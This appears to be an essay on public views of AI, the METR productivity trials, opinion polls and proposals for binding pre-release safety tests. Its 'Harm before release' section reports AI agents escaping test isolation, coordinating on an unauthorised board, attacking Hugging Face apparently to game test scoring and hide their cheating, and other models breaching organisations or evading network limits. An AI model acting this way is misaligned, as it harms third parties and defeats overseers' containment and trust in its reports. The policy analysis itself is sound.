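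To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them on how well the models' answers matched people's predicted expectations. Each score depends on α, which is how bad a wrong answer is relative to a missed chance to use the model. A person should use the model only when the chance of a right answer is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 had the best match of the eight, at 0.569. At 99% it had the worst, at 0.379, while the small and weak Alpaca had the best, at 0.392. The difference at 99% is slight, and the expectations were BERT's predictions of what people would expect, but the result suggests that a strong model can mislead careful users more than a weak one, because they have seen it do so much.

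This is a reason to expect the public to both underrate and overrate AI, with the same person sometimes doing both in the same week. Expecting both also fits Karpathy's description of uneven abilities better than concluding that people rate AI too high or too low.

### Experts and the stopwatch

Professional knowledge doesn't stop people from misjudging AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers. Each listed real tasks in a familiar open-source project and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. The programmers recorded their hours, and most also recorded their screens.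 When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The predictions were badly wrong. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it, while machine learning experts predicted 62 and economists 61. The actual average was 119. Afterward, the programmers still believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes, so weeks of direct experience had hardly corrected them. Shumer may be describing his four-hour absences and perfect apps correctly, but his sense of how much time AI saves him is the kind of estimate that went wrong in the trial.

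The researchers warned that much of the slowdown probably came from working on large, mature projects with high standards, and that later models might do better. METR (2025) later wrote that "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

This was wise, because the slowdown did not last. METR (2026) described a second trial, begun in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With newer tools, the original ten finished their tasks 18% faster when they could use AI, and the new participants finished 4% faster. Neither result is firm, because the confidence intervals run from 38% faster to 9% slower for the first group and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the second. A separate reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall gain of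 about 6% and finds gains of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

The true gain is probably larger, because some programmers had begun refusing to join a study that made them do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take them twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. METR (2026), in its February progress report, still concluded that recent models speed programmers up materially. Its estimate of how much rests partly on conversations with participants, which call for caution because programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped them.

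The 19% slowdown that people cited in the summer of 2025 came from the best experiment available at the time. By the following spring, many programmers had stopped using the tools it tested, and METR was considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or a return to fixed tasks, to measure the effects of newer tools.

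## Whether information changes public views, and what the public asks for

Programmers who time their own work can misjudge AI by a wide margin, so it is not surprising that other people do too. Science communication researchers have long studied whether giving people more information brings their opinions closer to those of experts, and many have come to doubt it.

### The deficit model

The *deficit model* holds that people fear or oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it, and that teaching them the facts would lead most of them to accept it. Critics usually trace the model to a 1985 Royal Society report, which argued that better public understanding of science would lead to better decisions and a more prosperous country. In Pew's 2024 surveys, experts were 39 percentage points more likely than the public to expect AI to be good for the United States. If the deficit model is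 right, that gap should shrink as the public learns what the experts know.

The best-known objection comes from Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University who interviewed sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto their hills, and the government banned the movement and slaughter of their sheep. Officials expected the ban to last about three weeks because they had relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils, which bind it. In the acid peat of the hills, it kept passing into the grass, and some farms stayed under restrictions until 2012. The scientists hardly consulted the farmers, who knew little physics but understood their land and flocks. The farmers also remembered earlier reassurances about the nuclear plant at nearby Sellafield. Wynne concluded that people judge the institution behind a claim as well as the claim,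 often for good reasons.

Later work offers limited support for the deficit model. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues pooled nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science also thought slightly better of it. But in a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults by Dan Kahan and colleagues, those who scored highest in science and mathematics were the most divided along cultural lines about climate change, not the most worried about it.

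### Three experiments on AI

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people react to being told that AI will soon take jobs. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, rated their worry, and gave their views on policies such as a universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation.

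Reading any of the forecasts made people modestly more worried about unemployment but didn't change which policies they supported. An earlier date didn't alarm them more than a later one. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the group given 2060 became significantly more worried than the group given no date, perhaps because 2060 seemed more believable.

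That explanation limits what we can learn from the experiment about the deficit model. If the participants didn't believe the forecast, they hadn't gained any knowledge. It was reasonable in March 2024 to doubt that AI would replace nurses by 2026. Groups of around 600 people are also too small to reliably detect a shift of two or three percentage points.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger experiment in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 formed a control group. The rest read one of three statements by an invented politician and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. The politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic statement, fewer and worse jobs in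 the pessimistic one, and a combination of the two in the balanced one. Each statement also included promises of matching policies.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions about it. The table gives the difference each statement made, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
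| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as an argument | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant change |

The pessimistic statement had the largest effects. It affected people's concern about job losses almost twice as much as their general wish for government action. Which statement people read made little difference to the particular policies they chose. All three slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education by similar amounts, although the optimistic politician had promised to promote AI. When the researchers went back to 2,991 of the participants about two months later, they found no difference between the groups.

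The effects were also about the same for people who knew little about AI as for everyone else. If ignorance were the main source of people's opinions, the least informed should have changed their views the most. But the statements were political arguments with few facts to learn, and Battiston and colleagues cite evidence that factual information has longer-lasting effects than this sort of priming.

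The third experiment, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), examined the complaint by Bender and others that describing software in human terms misleads people about it. Between January and May 2026, 815 American adults answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of published articles, and answered questions again. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same passage with "the mechanisms behind them" in place of those words. A second pair of texts varied the wording in the same way for recommendation systems, which pick what people see on Netflix or Amazon.

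The wording made almost no difference. On 12 of 13 measures, including whether AI will replace human experts and whether people might lose control of it, the results favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Bender helped run an earlier experiment in 2024 that also found no overall effect of such language on trust. She could still be right about the effect of years of exposure, which a session of under an hour can't measure.

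The remaining 97 of the 815 participants read articles warning of catastrophe instead. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The data on testing were about 37 times more probable if reading the articles had shifted people's views than if it had not. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the shift. The evidence is weaker than the ratio suggests, because there was no comparison group for these participants and the questions on testing were different before and after the reading, though the question about society was the same. The articles did not clearly change people's views on losing control of AI, which is surprising given their subject.

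None of the three experiments told people what current systems can do and then checked whether their opinions changed. The closest test is a 2025 study by Anelli and others, described by Battiston and colleagues. Workers watched a language model do the task they do most often, and this changed their support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for redistribution. A demonstration from someone's own job may therefore change views when forecasts and speeches don't, and the study is worth repeating with current models.

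News events seem to have had little effect on people's overall judgement of AI. Between March and September 2026, Americans read that AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, and that leading AI executives wanted a slowdown. In September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good. These figures had changed little since March.

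### What people ask for

The most direct evidence that people want tests comes from California. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) polled 1,601 adults in June and July 2025. It found that 77% agreed, including 57% who agreed strongly, that the government should require safety tests of companies' most advanced AI and a detailed plan for preventing harm.

This is a large majority, but the question combined two things, so a person who cared only about the plan would also have said yes. It didn't mention any cost or specify who would do the testing, whether the test had to come before release, or what would happen if a system failed. People who want a regulator to block unsafe models could agree with it, and so could people who want companies to test their own products and publish the results.

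Quinnipiac's September poll did mention a drawback when it asked about requiring companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour, with 9% against. Another question offered four choices about pace. Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report on the poll, gives the full results: 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose, 14% wanted the present pace and 5% a faster one. The 30% is the closest any of these polls comes to measuring how many people would hold AI back until it is tested.

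Other pollsters find the same preference for a slower pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Pew's February survey, about two-thirds said AI was advancing too fast and 2% said too slowly. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said too fast and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

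Support is weaker when the question is whether a slowdown would be good. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September in which 55% called it a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the CBS News poll from the same month, in which most respondents thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China. Very few wanted to stop it completely. That fits with the Quinnipiac result, because the 30% who chose a halt were choosing one that would end once an evaluation was possible.

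### Distrust of the testers

The people who want tests mostly distrust those who would order or run them. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop AI responsibly. In May, CBS News (2026) found that two-thirds doubted government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 86% of the same respondents supported independent standards, at least 60% held both views.

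People who distrust companies have a clear reason to support outside standards. Distrust of government is harder to reconcile with that support. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 national survey of Americans and found that people with more trust in government were more likely to favour regulating AI, while those with more trust in AI companies were less likely to. One would therefore expect support for required tests to fall as confidence in government falls, yet it remains very high.

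Party politics explains part of this. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans without confidence in the government's regulation of AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. The two parties' supporters can't have moved in opposite directions just because they learned more about AI regulation in those two years. Many respondents were probably judging the administration in office, and people can doubt an administration while still wanting a law that will outlast it. Similarly, Wynne found that farmers in Cumbria judged official statements by the officials' record.

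The word "independent" in Quinnipiac's question may also have raised support, since it let respondents imagine a tester they would trust. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that real evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine. It quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member who wrote two laws on AI auditors, as saying that evaluators are careful about what they say because they want the companies to let them back in. A public that distrusts both companies and government might well distrust a tester that depends on either for money or access. None of these polls included a question about who should run the tests, so we don't know how much of the 86% support would remain if respondents were told who the tester was.

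### A say without expertise

In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence called for strong public support before anyone builds AI that surpasses people. The case for giving the public a say in ordinary deployment rests on the difference between measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it. Suppose a test shows that a model that renews prescriptions makes a dangerous error once in 50,000 cases. A computer scientist has no special authority to decide whether faster, cheaper renewals justify that risk. The people who take the medicine have a claim to be heard, even if they can't explain how the model works.

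The opposing argument is based on the principle in medical ethics that a patient's consent to an operation counts for little if she doesn't understand what the surgeon will do. Only 28% of Americans in the Searchlight survey could identify how a chatbot produces its answers. On this view, the rest are judging an imagined machine when they approve or reject a deployment.

But medical consent requires less than this. A patient has to understand an operation's likely results, its risks and the alternatives, but not how an anaesthetic acts on the brain. The argument also counts against companies that release models without asking anyone. If uninformed approval means little, millions of people signing up for a chatbot doesn't show that they accept its risks. People therefore need reliable information about a system's errors before they decide, which independent tests could provide.

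Public opinion looks settled on the aims of AI policy but weak on the means. Different pollsters get similar answers about pace, and neither Menon and Zhang's forecasts nor a summer of incidents changed people's views much. But in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, opposite speeches raised support for the same list of policies, and although about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, only around 3% of the sample did. Politicians can reasonably treat the wish for slower and safer development as real, but they have little basis for concluding that the public wants a particular kind of test.

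People might form firmer views on the means if they had the time and material to do so. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways: they argued for their views themselves, had an AI agent argue for them, or gave their views to a single AI model that decided. Most preferred to take part themselves, and they changed their views on the policy more when they did. The other participants in these discussions were AI agents playing members of the public, so the experiment doesn't show how a group made up only of people would behave. Most of the researchers also work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI. Still, the results don't suggest that the public wants to leave the subject to experts.

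In May 2026, the Engaged California programme began asking California residents how AI affects their work and what the government should do about it, with live discussions to follow. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) reports that an order from the governor tells state departments to use the findings "to the extent practicable", which gives the departments wide discretion to ignore the results. The participants are volunteers, so they may not resemble the state as a whole, and the programme covers jobs but not when a model should be released.

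Public input could change what evaluators test for. When Klaus and colleagues asked Californians which AI risks concerned them most, 72% named loss of privacy, 65% spam or fraud, and 56% loss of human control over AI. Only 38% named help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a danger that has been central to the debate about California's laws on advanced AI. Under the deficit model, ignorance would explain this ranking, and Klaus and colleagues accept that people may have heard less about weapons. But respondents may also have been thinking of the harms they were most likely to suffer themselves, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

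## The case for a binding test before release

The pollsters who asked Americans about safety tests in 2025 and 2026 did not ask what should happen to a model that fails. Supporters of a *binding test* say nobody outside the company should get the model until it has passed, and someone other than the company should decide whether it has. In 2026 a Nobel laureate, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the leaders of more than 30 countries all called for steps in this direction. Their proposals differ in who would run the test and what a pass would mean, and some are weaker than headlines made them sound.

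### Why the test should come first

The argument begins with irreversible harm. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), other people copy them, and no later order can bring back every copy. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch off a dangerous model, but that doesn't help anyone already infected with a virus that somebody built on the model's advice.

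Some AI dangers would do less lasting harm. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, thinks an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl could come by the end of 2027. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026), a Hungarian report on his interview with the Guardian, lists his examples as severe power cuts and a financial system paralysed for a week. He thought the world could recover from either. The premise about permanent harm therefore holds better for engineered diseases and published model weights than for most cyberattacks.

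Competition gives AI companies a reason to hurry. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of July 2026, Hassabis describes an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress is outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. He runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies in the race, so this is partly an admission. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes Hinton's harsher view that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks but would "rather have the money". Nobody can test that opinion about their motives, but the argument about the race doesn't depend on it. If one company spends an extra month on tests and its rival doesn't, the careful company loses customers, even if the people at both would have preferred to wait. A rule that binds everyone removes that disadvantage,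 which may be why some heads of AI companies are asking for one.

The last premise is that users cannot judge the risks for themselves. The programmers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected their own working speed, even after weeks of using it, and dangerous abilities are harder to see than speed. Using a chatbot for letters and recipes doesn't reveal whether it could help a trained biologist make a pathogen. Many of the people at risk also never chose to use the model. A patient whose hospital loses its computers to a cyberattack has no say in which AI the attacker used. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for testing before release, because no company could afford to compensate the victims of a pandemic.

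The companies' incentives are a reason for someone else to run the test, and the permanence of some harm is a reason to run it before release. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, that the test should be compulsory because a lab can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement at any time, and is most likely to do so when it has the most to lose from the result. A supporter of binding tests must also show that a test can find the dangers in question and that the harm it prevents outweighs what is lost by waiting.

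### What the proposals would require

Two of the main proposals date from autumn 2025. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September, and the Statement on Superintelligence followed in October. The other three are from 2026: a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, Hassabis's essay, and Hinton's call in November for an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

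| Proposal | Who tests | What counts as passing | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A programme in the US Department of Energy | No pass mark; the developer must take part | Congress, later, on the Energy Secretary's advice |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Not specified | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Not specified |
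| Anthropic | The developer, then an independent evaluator | No significant risk of catastrophe in four areas, with safeguards on | A government agency, perhaps only through the courts |
| Hassabis | A standards body with federal agencies and national laboratories | Meeting the body's protocol | The standards body, at first without binding force |
| Hinton | The developer, which supplies the evidence | Good statistical evidence of more good than harm | An independent authority |

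The senators' bill would cover systems that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The Department of Energy already has staff and buildings for classified tests because it runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. A company that deployed a covered system without taking part in testing would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but a company that took part and did badly would break no rule. The Energy Secretary would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might lead to licences.

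The Statement on Superintelligence sets a much stricter requirement, but only for AI that would far surpass people. It calls for a ban on developing such systems until its two conditions are met, and Hinton is among the signatories. It doesn't specify who would announce that scientists had reached a consensus. Researchers are so divided that the ban could last for decades, and some signatories would be content with that. The ban wouldn't affect the release of a model like GPT-6 Astra unless someone classed it as superintelligent.

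Hassabis models his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Labs would at first share their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass before it could be deployed in the United States. The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. It would revise the tests about every three months and eventually write its own, which labs would not see in advance, so that nobody could train a model specifically to pass them. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis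 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Hassabis would also choose which models to test differently, using scores on a set of benchmarks where the senators and Anthropic count training operations. This would catch a cheap model that is as capable as an expensive one, but the result would depend on elicitation. Astra's two scores on the same ARC test were 37 points apart, and a company that wanted to avoid review could report the run with the weaker harness. Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry prestige, which would give companies a reason to report their higher scores. He doesn't say how well a model would have to do on the safety tests themselves.

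Hinton has made his proposal at least twice. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports that he said on a podcast in October 2026 that a company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA of a new drug, and that this "seems like the very least we should have for AI". In November he told the Guardian that companies should have to show an independent authority that a model does more good than harm. He mentioned thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and accused the technology companies of wanting to handle AI the same way, by releasing it first and facing lawsuits afterwards.

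The history of thalidomide supports him, though in a less obvious way than he suggests. A German company put the drug on sale in 1957, and more than 10,000 children were born with deformities, mostly in Europe. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept it off the market. She did not know that it caused birth defects, but she thought the applicant's evidence of safety was poor. She was still sending the application back in November 1961, when a German doctor connected the drug with the deformities. Under the law at the time, the drug could have gone on sale after 60 days unless she kept objecting. In 1962 Congress changed the law to keep new drugs off the market until the FDA approves them. Kelsey's review worked by delaying the sale until evidence arrived from elsewhere, rather than by detecting the harm itself.

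The analogy is weaker on what counts as a pass. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, after trials that compare patients who take it with patients who don't, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The same model may save a programmer an afternoon of work and help a fraudster, and nobody has proposed a common unit for weighing such benefits against such harms. Anthropic and Hassabis avoid this problem by asking only about a few severe harms. Libnanews, in a commentary on Hinton's idea, notes that a model can also gain new tools after its release, so a favourable verdict covers only the uses and conditions that the testers examined.

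### One model under Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's text is the most detailed of the five, and the press described it as the strictest. Quartz (2026) reported that it would give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. A hypothetical example, involving a model called Heron, illustrates the extent of that authority.

Suppose a company earns $2 billion a year from AI and trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic's framework would cover this company because the framework sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations for developers that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A smaller company that earned $300 million, spent $800 million on research and trained an identical model would have no duties under the framework. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to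 train and that a threshold based on capability may then make more sense.

The company tests Heron for four risks: help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over the model, and automated research that could make the first three worse. It finds that Heron can guide a trained biologist through some steps towards making a dangerous virus, but that its filters stop nearly all requests for such help. It judges the remaining risk to be low, publishes a *system card* summarising the tests and their results, and releases Heron in January. The framework doesn't require anyone outside the company to agree before release.

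The company also has to publish a risk report on all its models at least every six months and regularly engage a qualified evaluator. The next report comes out in April. The evaluator, who has no financial interest in the company, gets the unredacted report, access to Heron and answers to reasonable questions. She finds that people can get past the filters fairly easily, and in a review published in June she calls the risk of a catastrophe significant.

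Under Anthropic's version, the government agency can now act on any of four grounds: the company has not completed and published the required documents, its evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator had too little time or access, or the company's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The fourth applies to Heron. The agency can seek a fine, a ban on the company's further covered models until it corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on access to Heron itself. Anthropic lists optional protections against abuse of these powers. One would make the agency go to court for each remedy, perhaps on a fast track, and another would forbid it to act on its own opinion of the risk.

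By this time Heron has been on sale for five months. If the evaluator had ruled against the company's previous model instead, the agency could have stopped Heron's release in January. The framework can therefore block a model before the public gets it, but it does so because of faults in an earlier model.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounds stricter. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which need a certificate before they carry passengers, and writes that the release of a model that doesn't meet high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarizes his position as support for a federal agency with the power to block releases from its first day. The framework lists that power as one of a range of options and says that governments could begin with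 something lighter because a mature field of independent evaluators does not yet exist. A legislator could get Amodei's version by adding one requirement to the framework, that an evaluator review each new model before release.

Without that addition, Hinton and Anthropic disagree about what should happen when the evidence is unclear. If the evaluator had found Heron's filters too hard to assess to reach a conclusion, Hinton's authority would keep the model off the market, while Anthropic's agency would leave it on sale. Inconclusive evaluations may well be common, because the field is young and the models change every few months, so I expect the default for unclear cases to matter more in practice than the list of risks.

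### The law in force

China already makes companies pass a review before they offer a chatbot to the public. Since 2023 they have had to register it with the internet regulator, and a 2024 technical standard sets pass marks. For example, 90% of the chatbot's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The standard mostly covers political content, discrimination and similar faults, so it shows that a state can run a binding test but provides little evidence about tests for catastrophic risk.

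The European Union requires developers to test for that kind of risk but does not require outside approval. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure that Anthropic uses. Article 55, which Libnanews summarises, requires the provider to evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

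A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign it promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model around the time of its release and, in most cases, to bring in outside evaluators. But each company tests its own models, writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and releases a model when it decides that the model meets them. The Commission can test a model itself, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but it will normally do so after the release.

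In September 2024 the Australian government proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI and for the most capable general-purpose models, including tests before deployment. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it set those guardrails aside in favour of existing laws and a new AI safety institute. In September 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, endorsed an international call for compulsory tests, but his endorsement did not itself create a legal duty in Australia.

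*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) came from the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it at the start, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The leaders want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want the United Nations to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when an AI system crosses an agreed threshold. The call sets no thresholds and is not binding. By November, 33 countries and Hinton supported it, according to Portfolio. The United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models, were not among the first signatories.

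Other international efforts are at a similar stage. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton joined 400 scientists in October in calling for a global body to contain AI. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes a declaration issued in Paris on 9 November, in which governments and several large AI companies pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents.

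A US executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government voluntary access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release so that it could test the models' hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the agency that does most of this work, has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic tests.

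The same government then stopped a model without any such process. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic published its framework, officials issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the company's Fable 5 model worldwide. Another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Anthropic complied but argued that the flaw didn't justify such a broad recall. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe.

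Sexton concludes from this episode that the government already has the veto over new models that opponents of a binding test often warn against. He thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but it received no such order, so customers could not tell whether officials had acted on the evidence or on their opinion of the company. A law would at least require officials to state a standard and apply it to everyone. It might not keep politics out, and Sexton admits that a future White House could also misuse a formal power over releases. His preferred safeguards are published evaluations and decisions that expire after a set time.

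### Harm before release

Thalidomide reached Americans even while Frances Kelsey was holding up the application to sell it. Because the rule covered only sales, the company could still give tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials. Nearly 20,000 patients took them, and at least 17 children were born with deformities.

AI has the same problem, which became hard to ignore in 2026. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's best explanation was that the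 agents were trying to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* adds that the agents appeared to have worked on ways to hide their cheating.

Anthropic disclosed a similar failure on 30 July. Three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest of these tests took place in April. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot.

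Portfolio reports that Hinton compared the Hugging Face attack to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, as a warning of something worse. The attack is an awkward example for anyone who wants only a test before release, because the agents broke into another company's server during a test. A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities could lead to more such accidents unless it also set containment rules. Under Anthropic's framework, evaluators with access to a model whose safeguards are reduced must protect it as carefully as the danger requires.

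The framework also covers some internal use. Risk reports must include models that a company uses only internally if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells. A company must also report a "Critical Safety Incident" to the government within 15 days. It isn't certain that the Hugging Face attack would have qualified, because nobody stole a model's weights and there were no reports of deaths or injuries. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the first condition seems to hold, but lawyers could dispute the second.

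Most proponents respond by moving the requirement earlier. Sexton wants safety evaluations to run throughout a model's development and to continue after release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model by emergency order while still in development. Private auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. Sexton objects that the bill still doesn't require anybody to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. Hassabis would let his standards body coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the situation became serious enough.

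OpenAI went further in one respect when it proposed in September that a developer should have to make a *safety case* before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. After the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people, Britain began requiring one for offshore oil platforms in the early 1990s, and an operator cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts its case. The method suits AI training fairly well, since it makes the company explain why its containment will hold and doesn't depend on a single test at the end. But it binds a company only if somebody else can reject the argument, and OpenAI's plan for national tests would give the testers no veto.

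An earlier requirement is also harder to enforce. Releases are public, but training runs happen inside data centres, so a regulator would have to rely on inspectors, employees who speak up, or the company's own reports. There is also less to test, because a half-trained model may not yet have the ability that will make the finished one dangerous. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids both difficulties by opposing any development of superintelligence for now. Hinton has said something similar about AI in general, telling CNN that it would be "foolish to keep developing these things" before people understand how to live with them.

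### Models that companies held back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld a model from the general public on safety grounds. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers with similar tools found them. Amodei later wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Sexton would require this kind of staggered release by law, with the defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first.

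After placing GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in September, OpenAI similarly planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. Under OpenAI's rules, the highest danger level led to stronger safeguards and a restricted release, but the model still went on sale that month. The company set the level, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

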